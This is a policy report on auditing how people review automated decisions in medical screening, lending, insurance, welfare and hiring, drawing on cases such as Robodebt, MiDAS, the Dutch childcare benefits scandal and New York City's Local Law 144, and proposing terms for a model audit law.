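Manufacturers in the EU must monitor medical devices after the devices go on sale. Complaints and incident reports can reveal a broken product, but they are less likely to reveal that a doctor accepted a plausible but wrong suggestion from software, because the error may go unnoticed at the time. Better monitoring would record the software's output and the doctor's decision, and compare both with what later happened to the patient.

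Breast screening is well suited to auditing how radiologists review software findings because some missed cancers appear before the next screening. Suppose a hospital finds 40 such cancers. In 15 cases, the software had marked the right spot and the radiologist dismissed it, which suggests that radiologists are rejecting good advice. In the other 25, neither the software nor the radiologist flagged the cancer. Some of those cancers may have been invisible at the time, so other radiologists should re-read the images, mixed with images from people without cancer, before anyone concludes that the first radiologist trusted the software too much.

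Sweden's MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in The Lancet in early 2026, tested how to divide the work of reading mammograms between software and radiologists. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, and the radiologists could see the scores.

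| | Two radiologists | Software and one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The new arrangement cut the number of readings by 44% and found more cancers. The small drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 20%. This is very good evidence for clinicians who argue that a compulsory second reading can waste scarce time.

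The Swedish trial doesn't show that radiologists reliably correct the software. The mammography experiment that gave radiologists deliberately wrong suggestions found that they often failed to correct them, and both results can be true if the software in Sweden was seldom wrong. The trial also doesn't support removing radiologists, because at least one looked at every mammogram. A hospital that wanted software to clear low-risk images without a radiologist would need a new trial, and one that adopted the Swedish arrangement with different software should keep counting the cancers that appear between screenings.

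## Credit, insurance and welfare payments

Lenders, insurers and benefits agencies all use software to decide who gets money, but some people have more ways around a bad decision than others. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, they can apply to another, although that bank may buy the same credit score. A benefits claimant has only one agency to deal with, and it may also use software to demand back money she has already spent on rent or to select her for a fraud investigation.

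In lending, the credit score often decides the outcome before anyone reads the file, as it did in the SCHUFA case. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, points out that the court could call the score decisive only because it knew that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If a bank doesn't disclose how often low scores lead to refusal, applicants and judges will struggle to find out whether it broke the law.

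### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a US lender that refuses a loan to notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or disclose the right to ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The text quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*, a bankers' forum thread, bars a lender from stating only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

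The reasons must also be the real ones. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), repeats the rule that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender whose model penalised an applicant for having an old car therefore has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023), from the law firm Covington, accepts this but argues that the circular went too far by demanding extra detail about factors that have no intuitive connection with the applicant's finances.

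In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal a regulation, so an auditor should take the criteria from Regulation B itself.

An accurate reason for a refusal doesn't show that a person reviewed the application, since software can list the factors without anyone reading the application. But the reason helps the applicant catch some mistakes. If the reason given is that her car is 14 years old, and it is actually four years old, she knows what to dispute.

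A refusal letter can also give the wrong reasons when a person overrides the software. Suppose the software recommends a loan, but a loan officer refuses it because she can't confirm the applicant's employer. If the lender's letters automatically list the factors that lowered the score, the applicant may read that his credit card balance is too high. He could then pay it off, apply again and be refused for the same undisclosed reason. An auditor should therefore check the letters for overridden cases separately.

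In the EU, people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The CJEU explained that right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the personal data had actually been used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

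### Validating the model doesn't test the loan officer

Banks have long checked their models. In 2011, US supervisors set out their expectations in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced its replacement, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026.

SR 26-2 keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which RiskTemplate (2026) says was also in the old guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and get the bank to make changes. This requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on the criticism. A good reviewer of loan applications needs much the same qualities, but to challenge the model's answer in one applicant's case rather than the model itself.

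Validation under SR 26-2 checks whether the model's design is sound and whether its outputs match what later happens, and the bank then keeps monitoring the model. None of this measures what loan officers do with the output. Suppose two banks use the same validated model. At each bank, it recommends refusing 10,000 applications, 500 of which should be approved under the bank's own lending criteria.

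| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that loan officers correct | 250 | 50 |
| Correct refusals that loan officers overturn | 95 | 950 |
| Errors left after review | 345 | 1,400 |

Bank A's officers remove almost a third of the model's errors and Bank B's officers nearly triple them, but the validators at both banks could write the same favourable report.

The Federal Reserve recognises in its guidance that even a sound model can be risky if people misuse it, and it wants users to understand a model's limitations. A bank could take that as a reason to test its loan officers, but the Federal Reserve does not ask banks to do this in the guidance.

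The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and its examples are the bank's own losses, misstated accounts and poor decisions. When a bank refuses a reliable borrower, it loses some interest, but the borrower may be unable to buy a house. The usual comparison of predictions with later events won't reveal this mistake either, because a refused borrower, like a detained defendant, never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. An auditor can find some of these mistakes by comparing refusals with the bank's written criteria.

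The Federal Reserve expects SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RiskTemplate puts the threshold under the old guidance at $1 billion. SR 26-2 doesn't cover simple rule-based software, generative AI or agentic AI. Supervisors won't criticize a bank for failing to follow it, but they may still act if poor model management results in unsafe practices or breaks the law. An auditor can use effective challenge as a standard for the bank's model team, but shouldn't report a departure from SR 26-2 as a legal breach.

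State supervisors have partly filled the gap on newer AI. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) describes an examination guide that a national organisation of state financial regulators released in September. The guide includes questions about generative AI and separate guidance on AI agents.

### What insurance examiners ask

US insurance regulators have come closer to asking about the human reviewer. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, has written optional questionnaires for examiners to send to insurers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* stresses that the questionnaires are not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Twelve states began trying them out in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

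Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* starts with an inventory of the insurer's AI systems, then covers governance, high-risk models and data. For systems that affect consumers directly, the insurer has to say whether a human is in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how staff find and resolve errors, and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system.

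The staffing question is very useful. Suppose an insurer has 20 claims examiners who each spend 1,200 hours a year reviewing claims. If they handle 60,000 claims a year between them, they have 24 minutes per claim. If the insurer then brings in software and keeps eight examiners, they have less than ten minutes per claim. The insurer may have a good explanation, for instance that the software now pays simple claims without them. Otherwise, it has probably used the software to replace the examiners who were supposed to check it.

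The NAIC also distinguishes between systems that automate a decision, augment it by suggesting an answer, or support it with information only. Its definition of direct consumer impact includes just the first two. A program that summarises a claimant's medical records without recommending anything would count as support, so the insurer might not report it as having direct consumer impact, even if the summary left out the injury. The examiner should ask about such programs separately.

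Version 7.0, from November 2026, is much more specific about human review. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners should consider whether the reviewer is qualified to judge the tool's performance and has real authority to reverse a decision, and whether overrides happen in practice. They should also consider whether the insurer can show that its review works, through measures such as override and escalation rates. The NAIC's working group planned to put this version up for adoption at a mid-November meeting.

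These questions are clearly better than a tick-box for "human in the loop", but an override rate means little unless the insurer also knows how often its software is wrong. The working group declined to adopt the formal standards of evidence that some commenters had proposed. Examiners can ask for documents to support what managers tell them, but must use the NAIC's existing handbooks to decide when a manager's statement is enough without them.

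### Robodebt and the missing payslips

A lender's mistake usually leaves the applicant without a loan, but a welfare agency can end up demanding money that people don't owe. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government wrongly claimed money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients under a scheme known as Robodebt.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed annual income. The scheme spread that income evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

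Suppose a woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reports earning nothing, and receives benefits. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights. The software averages her annual income of $26,000 over the whole year and counts $1,000 as unreported income in each fortnight she was unemployed. If the benefit is reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

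Before the scheme, staff typically investigated such a mismatch, if necessary by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to disprove the debt by finding payslips, sometimes from years earlier. So no staff member established what she had earned in each fortnight, although someone should have. A reviewer at the end would have helped very little if they saw only the averaged figures, because the arithmetic was correct.

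Outside the agency, members of the tribunal that heard appeals rejected debts based on averaging. The government didn't appeal those decisions or change the scheme, and it kept sending letters to everyone else. In November 2019 it finally conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. An auditor who reads successful appeals should therefore check whether the agency corrected only the appellant's case or every case with the same fault.

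### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further by automating accusations of fraud. From 2013 to 2015, its MiDAS system compared claimants' reports with employers' records. If the two didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could treat an unsatisfactory answer, or no answer, as fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they no longer needed benefits.

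A claimant who had received $2,000 could have to repay it and pay a penalty of four times that amount, a total of $10,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is very weak evidence of intent. The employer may have entered the wrong date, or the claimant may have misunderstood a question. In many cases, no member of staff considered these possibilities before the agency found fraud. The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that most of the fully automatic fraud findings were wrong. Errors were also common in cases where staff were involved, so requiring a human signature wouldn't have been enough to fix the system.

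MiDAS gives auditors a reason to check separately whether a claimant was overpaid and whether she meant to deceive the agency, because an agency may record the two questions as one. Payslips can usually settle whether she was overpaid. Judging her intent requires other evidence, which a reviewer who confirms the overpayment hasn't yet examined.

### The Dutch officials who couldn't see the reasons

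In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority, which also paid these benefits, used a risk model to score applications. The model's factors included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority sent the highest-scoring applications to staff for manual checks, but staff weren't told why an application had scored high.

An official who receives a file marked "high risk" with no explanation can't check whether the suspicion is justified. She can only search the whole file for something wrong, and many honest applicants will have made a small mistake.

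The authority then treated small mistakes harshly. If a parent received €12,000 towards childcare in a year but failed to pay €300 of her own contribution to the provider, the authority could reclaim all €12,000 instead of slightly reducing the benefit. Courts accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. A reviewer could therefore have ruined a family even after getting the facts right and applying the rule as instructed.

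Managers also overruled objections, including a 2017 warning from a senior legal adviser at the authority that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families and brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Testing officials with planted cases would not have uncovered the harshest part of the scandal, because the expected answers would have followed the same rule. An auditor who sees a €12,000 demand over a €300 mistake should report it even if every reviewer passed the test.

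### Poland's job seekers

Polish employment offices used software for a milder decision that had similar problems. From 2014, a clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned the person one of three profiles. The profile determined what kinds of help the person could get, and people with the third profile could get very little.

Clerks rarely changed the profile, partly because some managers, according to the EDPS, discouraged it. Time probably mattered too, since a clerk with people waiting had little reason to dispute a result that the office would accept without question.

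The number of changed profiles may understate the clerks' influence, however. If a clerk thought someone needed training, she could record an ambiguous answer in the way most likely to produce the profile she wanted. The log would show that she agreed with the software, although she had influenced its result. An auditor should compare a sample of recorded answers with what the job seekers say they told the clerk. The government abandoned the profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of its legal basis.

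### Choosing whom to investigate

Software that selects people for investigation is a harder case. An official decides whether each person did something wrong, and the software itself doesn't refuse anything or raise a debt. But the official sees only the people the software selected.

The Dutch data protection authority set out its position in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which answers a question from the finance ministry about tax returns and benefit applications. It would allow automated risk selection without a special law under five conditions:

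- the agency has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it
- it checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway
- being selected has no consequences for the person until after meaningful human intervention
- selection doesn't automatically have other significant effects, such as the agency sharing the result with other bodies
- the person can find out about the selection.

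Under this approach, an ordinary check of a tax return is not a significant effect, even if it takes some of the taxpayer's time or makes a mistake more likely to be found, but an unannounced home visit is. If the computer in effect decides who gets a visit, and the official doesn't know how the selection rule works, the regulator considers the decision fully automated and unlawful unless a specific law allows it. The Dutch benefits officials who received unexplained risk scores would have failed this test.

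The official also has to check whether the assumption behind the selection holds for this person. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a rule that selects first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes in their tax returns. The official should check whether this homeowner made a mistake. An auditor can test whether officials do this by asking them why the software selected a particular file and comparing their answers with the rule.

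Lawyers disagree about whether the regulator is too lenient. In March 2024 the Dutch state's own lawyers had concluded that selecting someone for an extra check based on a profile was probably a fully automated decision with a significant effect. Çapkurt explains that this alarmed the cabinet because no sector had a law permitting such selection. If the lawyers were right, all risk profiling by Dutch public bodies was unlawful. The cabinet adopted the regulator's more convenient answer. Çapkurt finds parts of that answer hard to reconcile with Article 22 and argues that it overlooks further requirements in European human rights law.

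The disagreement is largely about how much an investigation harms someone who has done nothing wrong. The regulator seems right that a letter asking for one receipt does very little harm. But it also accepts that the effects can add up, for example if being selected one year leads to being selected in later years, with a full check each time. An auditor who looks at only one year's files will miss this, so the sample should follow selected people over several years.

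Biased selection can persist even if every investigator is careful and correct. Suppose a benefits agency has two groups of 10,000 claimants, and 10% of each group have an error in their file. The software selects 900 people from group A and 300 from group B for investigation, and within each group its choices are no better than chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with an error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
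| Selected for investigation | 900 | 300 |
| Errors found | 90 | 30 |
| People investigated who had no error | 810 | 270 |

The agency's records now contain three times as many errors for group A, although people in both groups make errors at the same rate. If a developer trains the next version on those records without correcting for how the agency chose its cases, that version may select even more people from group A. Reviewers who blindly re-reviewed the 1,200 investigations would find nothing wrong with them.

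The auditor can expose the problem by having the agency also investigate, say, 500 claimants chosen at random from each group. It should find about 50 errors in each. The auditor can also compare how often investigations find an error. The rate here is 10% in both groups, which gives the agency no reason to investigate one of them three times as often. Random investigations burden some innocent people too, so the agency should use the least intrusive check that can reveal an error, such as a request for a document.

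Çapkurt cites two Dutch cases. The student finance agency's profiling of students led to indirect discrimination, and a Rotterdam algorithm marked young mothers and people with limited Dutch as likely to commit welfare fraud. Agencies may not recognise their own profiling. Amsterdam's audit office examined three algorithms, including one for finding illegal subletting, and concluded that they involved profiling, although the city had said they didn't. The audit office suspected that officials found the word embarrassing.

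Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also points out that when software marks 1% of applications as risky, it has profiled the other 99% too, by labelling them low-risk. Applicants with that label rarely have cause to complain, but the auditor needs some of their files to judge whether the selection makes sense.

### Testing the reasons and the debt

An audit of lending must also test the reasons given to applicants. The auditor can draw 300 refusals at random, change only the factor named in each letter, and recalculate the score. If the letter gives low income as the reason, but doubling the income barely changes the score, income was probably not a principal reason. Models can combine factors in complicated ways, so the auditor should investigate further before finding fault on the basis of one such result. Where a loan officer made the decision, the auditor should compare the letter with the officer's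 notes instead.

In welfare, the auditor has to test whether the debt exists. For a random sample of demands, an expert recalculates what the person was entitled to in each payment period, using only the evidence the agency held when it demanded repayment. Suppose that of 400 debts, the evidence proves 260, disproves 40 and is insufficient for the other 100. The agency had no adequate basis for demanding money in 140 cases, or 35%, and a reviewer who confirmed those debts did so without proof. If the agency counted only the 40 as errors, it would report an error rate of 10%. The auditor shouldn't let it count the 100 as correct just because the recipients never replied.

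Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises that software should set aside bills that are due soon and are either surprising or large relative to what the person can afford, so that she can respond before the agency decides. It gives this advice because she may have to do something irreversible to find the money. If a woman sells her car to pay a false debt of $5,200 and loses the job she drove to, a refund a year later won't get her job back.

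## Who should audit and on what terms

Few auditors have everything they need to recalculate a welfare debt or decide a refused application again: the agency's files, access to its staff, and enough independence to report results the agency won't like.

| Auditor | Independence | Access to files and staff | Expertise | Cost | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Weak, because it works for the organisation | Very good | Knows the work, but may never have tested reviewers | Low | Usually none |
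| Paid outside firm | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract allows | Varies a lot | High | Usually up to the client |
| Regulator | Good | Good, if it has legal powers and uses them | Often short of specialists | Taxpayers pay, so audits are few | Good |
| Public audit office | Very good | Very good in government, usually none in companies | Strong on auditing, weaker on software | Taxpayers pay, so audits are few | Very good |
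| Researchers and civil society groups | Very good, unless a funder has an interest | Usually public material only | Often excellent | Low for the organisation | Very good |

An internal team can easily run tests year-round, but if the results embarrassed the head of the unit, applicants would probably never hear about them. Outside researchers are freer to publish but less able to run such tests. In *Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector*, Bateman and Powles (2021) scored the legal rules around four government systems against six criteria, each worth up to four points. The rules around Robodebt got 8 out of 24, and those around COMPAS got 4. Bateman and Powles needed nobody's permission to do this, but their scores don't measure how often a judge corrected a mistaken COMPAS rating.

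### New York City's hiring law

New York City relies on paid outside firms. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Employers that use such software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

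The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that employers don't have to act on the results.

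The audit required by law does not cover the decisions of the recruiter who uses the tool. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the software shortlists 500 of the men and 450 of the women. The published ratio is 0.9. If a recruiter then interviews 100 of the shortlisted men and 45 of the shortlisted women, women are less than half as likely as men to get an interview, but the published ratio is still 0.9 because it doesn't include the recruiter's choices.

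### Employers who judge their own exemption

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test in any of three situations:

- the employer relies on its output alone
- the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion
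- the employer uses its output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had led to.

If an employer's written policy gives equal weight to the software's score, the CV and a test of written English, then on paper the law doesn't cover the software, and the employer doesn't have to hire an auditor. Its recruiters might still reject everyone with a low score. An auditor could discover this from the records, but the employer can avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters use their own judgement, a claim that only an audit could test.

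Two employers can also use the same software and have different duties. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* describes state bills that would cover employers whose managers play the predominant role in decisions.

Wright and colleagues studied how employers used this freedom. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and only 13 had posted a notice. Of the 26 that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

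The 373 employers without an audit hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided they were exempt, and others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Some employers probably hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a low ratio can give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so an employer may consider it safer to break the audit law.

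### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing every Local Law 144 audit they could, 116 in total. Some results were bad, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, but the figures were often unreliable.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose an employer's records identify 100 applicants as women, 50 of whom the tool selected, and don't give the sex of another 100. If those 100 were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected only 25% of women. If it selected 50% of men, the true ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.5, although the published ratio would be 1. Under worst-case assumptions like these, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8, but the share fell to 28% when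 they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

About one in six reports used test data instead of records from real hiring, and some of that data came from a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. One audit firm declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

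The rules left auditors to work out for themselves how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

### The state's audit of the city

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 "ineffective".

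The New York State Comptroller's staff phoned New York City's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that carries out audits under the law. The department had also checked 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

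The department was badly prepared for this work. Mayuga (2025) told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. But Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department made too little use of technical help available from another city office.

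The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That isn't reassuring, because most test complaints didn't reach it and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to develop ways of finding violations without them.

Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner and, since September, a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. They could find more missing audits, but the law still exempts many tools and doesn't require tests of recruiters. Connecticut has borrowed parts of New York's approach for a law that takes effect in October 2027, but Cunningham and Witt explain that it only requires employers to notify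 people about their tools, not to audit the tools.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

Companies can't exempt themselves from audits under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, because the European Commission designates the very large platforms and search engines it covers, mainly by their number of users. As DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains, each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance with the Act. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the report must recommend specific measures. The platform must publish the report.

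These auditors can see much more than someone reading a hiring website, because the platform has to give them access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. They also have to consider human review, because the Act prohibits platforms from using automation alone to decide users' complaints about removed posts.

The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, which is the weakest part of the design. The Act prohibits fees that depend on the result, and Agence Europe's *DSA, the Commission adopts a delegated act* reports that platforms must follow set steps to verify an auditor's independence. These rules help, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

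The public can at least read the results. X, for example, published its 2024 report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*. It is harder to tell what such audits change. A platform must respond to a critical report within a month, but it may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. Someone then has to check a year later whether the platform did what it promised in its response.

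### Public audit offices

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and performance, chooses what to audit and isn't paid by the agencies it audits. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so in 2021 the Court wrote one in consultation with public bodies. It then examined nine government algorithms and found that six didn't meet the requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The nine ranged from a program that sends traffic fines to the right address to software that partly automates decisions on housing benefit.

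The requirements may have had a more lasting effect than the nine verdicts, because other auditors can use them. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, in the INTOSAI Journal, presented them to public audit offices around the world. The Court also warned that withdrawing an algorithm can leave officials with more manual work and fewer warnings of misuse, so an auditor who recommends withdrawal should check what will replace the algorithm.

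An audit office can expose failures but relies on ministers to fix them, and progress across the Dutch government has been slow. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the Court later counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. Agencies hadn't properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the official register.

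Audit offices also have limited capacity. A survey cited in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* found that fewer than one in ten local audit offices in the Netherlands had studied algorithms in the previous five years. Many could afford only one or two studies a year in total. The regulator therefore wants a legal duty to audit high-risk algorithms, including those that don't count as AI.

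### A model mandate

A law could combine the breadth of New York's requirement, the access that platform auditors have, and the independence of a public audit office. It might contain the following clauses, though the exact numbers are open to debate.

> This law applies to every organisation that uses an automated decision system in significant decisions, whatever part people play in those decisions. The organisation must register the system before using it.

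Under this clause, an employer can't avoid an audit by saying that recruiters are involved in its decisions, because the audit examines what those recruiters do. Registration, which Gerchick and colleagues also recommend, makes a missing audit easy to spot. But organisations may forget to register a system or choose not to. New York City already relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). Providers should therefore have to give the regulator a list of their customers, so that it can check for unregistered systems.

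The regulator appoints the auditor and pays a fixed fee, which it recovers from the audited organisation. For public bodies, the public audit office does this instead.

This removes the auditor's main reason to please the organisation. The concern is realistic. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution which found that companies and outside auditors had reported false data. The auditor also shouldn't sell the organisation any other services in the year before or after the audit.

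The auditor must estimate how often reviewers catch the automated system's errors and how often they wrongly override it, and compare results for different groups before and after the human decision.

The auditor would normally use blind re-review and planted cases, and would have to justify leaving either out. Comparing results after the human decision would have exposed the recruiter who interviewed 100 men and 45 women.

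The organisation and the provider must let the auditor choose the cases, read the original files and logs, and speak to reviewers in private. The auditor must keep personal information confidential.

Providers need their own duty to cooperate with auditors. New York's law binds only employers, most of whom rent their tools, and auditors have struggled to get the data they need. To protect applicants, the auditor can read live cases on the organisation's computers and take away only anonymous results. An auditor who finds a wrongful refusal should still report it to the organisation immediately, so the applicant doesn't have to wait for the final report.

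The organisation must have a full audit every year. It must also have its reviewers retested within a month if the provider substantially changes the software, the number of cases per reviewer rises by a quarter, or half of the reviewers leave.

A full audit after every software update would be impractical, because some providers release updates every few weeks. A short test with planted cases would usually be enough, followed by a full audit if the catch rate had clearly fallen. The regulator should also schedule the yearly audits itself. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from the first year of New York's law, but could find second-year follow-ups for only 13 of them.

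> The auditor must send the report directly to the regulator, which publishes it within 30 days and keeps earlier reports online. The regulator may remove personal information, trade secrets and planted cases that the auditor will use again.

Audit reports should be published so that an organisation can't pay for an audit and hide the result. Old reports should stay online too, because some of New York's employers and auditors replaced one year's audit with the next at the same web address. The organisation should be able to publish a reply alongside the report, for instance to say that it has since hired more reviewers.

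An auditor who misreports results, knowingly or through serious carelessness, must repay the fee and compensate anyone who suffered a loss by relying on the report. The regulator may also ban the auditor from future work.

To find careless auditors, the regulator should have someone else repeat a small random sample of audits. In New York, two public bodies checked the same 32 companies, and one found at least 17 times as many possible problems as the other. Auditors shouldn't be liable for honest sampling error or for every wrong decision the audited organisation makes. If they were, they would have to buy expensive insurance and would probably write reports too vague to be proved wrong.

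### Cost, secrecy and audits as cover

A large agency can afford an audit on these terms. If two experts each spent 333 hours re-reviewing 1,000 of the invented agency's files at £60 an hour, their work would cost about £40,000, or a little over £3 for each of its 12,000 recommended refusals. A small lender with 300 refusals a year would find an audit harder to afford. Two experts would each need 100 hours to read all of its files, which would cost £12,000, or £40 per refusal.

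Small organisations that use the same software could share an audit, but pooling their files would make it hard to identify which ones review poorly, a problem New York's audits also had. If ten lenders each contributed 40 files, the auditor would learn how well their reviewers did on average but couldn't tell which lender's reviewers were careless. A reasonable compromise would be a shared audit every year, plus a cheap check of each lender's logs and staffing. Any lender that failed the check would need its own full audit. Exempting small organisations would be simpler, but an applicant loses just as much when a small lender wrongly refuses a loan.

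Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than companies may suggest. An auditor of human review can usually do without the code, as in the nH Predict lawsuit. If the provider's formula matters, the auditor can inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers' catch rate shouldn't count as a trade secret, because the organisation is asking the public to trust those reviewers.

The worry that organisations will use audits to protect their reputations is harder to answer. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that claimed its bias audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases". The regulator could require any organisation that advertises an audit to state the catch rate and the mistaken override rate. An organisation whose reviewers corrected only 25% of wrong refusals would then have little to gain from advertising its audit.

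Even accurate figures can make a bad system look respectable. Reviewers can score well while correctly applying a harsh rule, such as the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The auditor should therefore be free to report harm that the required tests don't measure, and a good result should never count as official approval of the system.

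## Enforcement and remedies when review fails

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut drivers off from work. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 the software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if they were flagged for suspected fraud or had low customer ratings. If a driver's ratings stayed low, it closed the account permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these automatic decisions.

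### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

The case began when 171 French drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which filed a collective complaint with France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. Because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, the Dutch authority led the investigation under the GDPR, and the CNIL helped to check the evidence. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" as the basis for the finding. By the time Uber was fined, six years after the complaint, it had stopped the practice.

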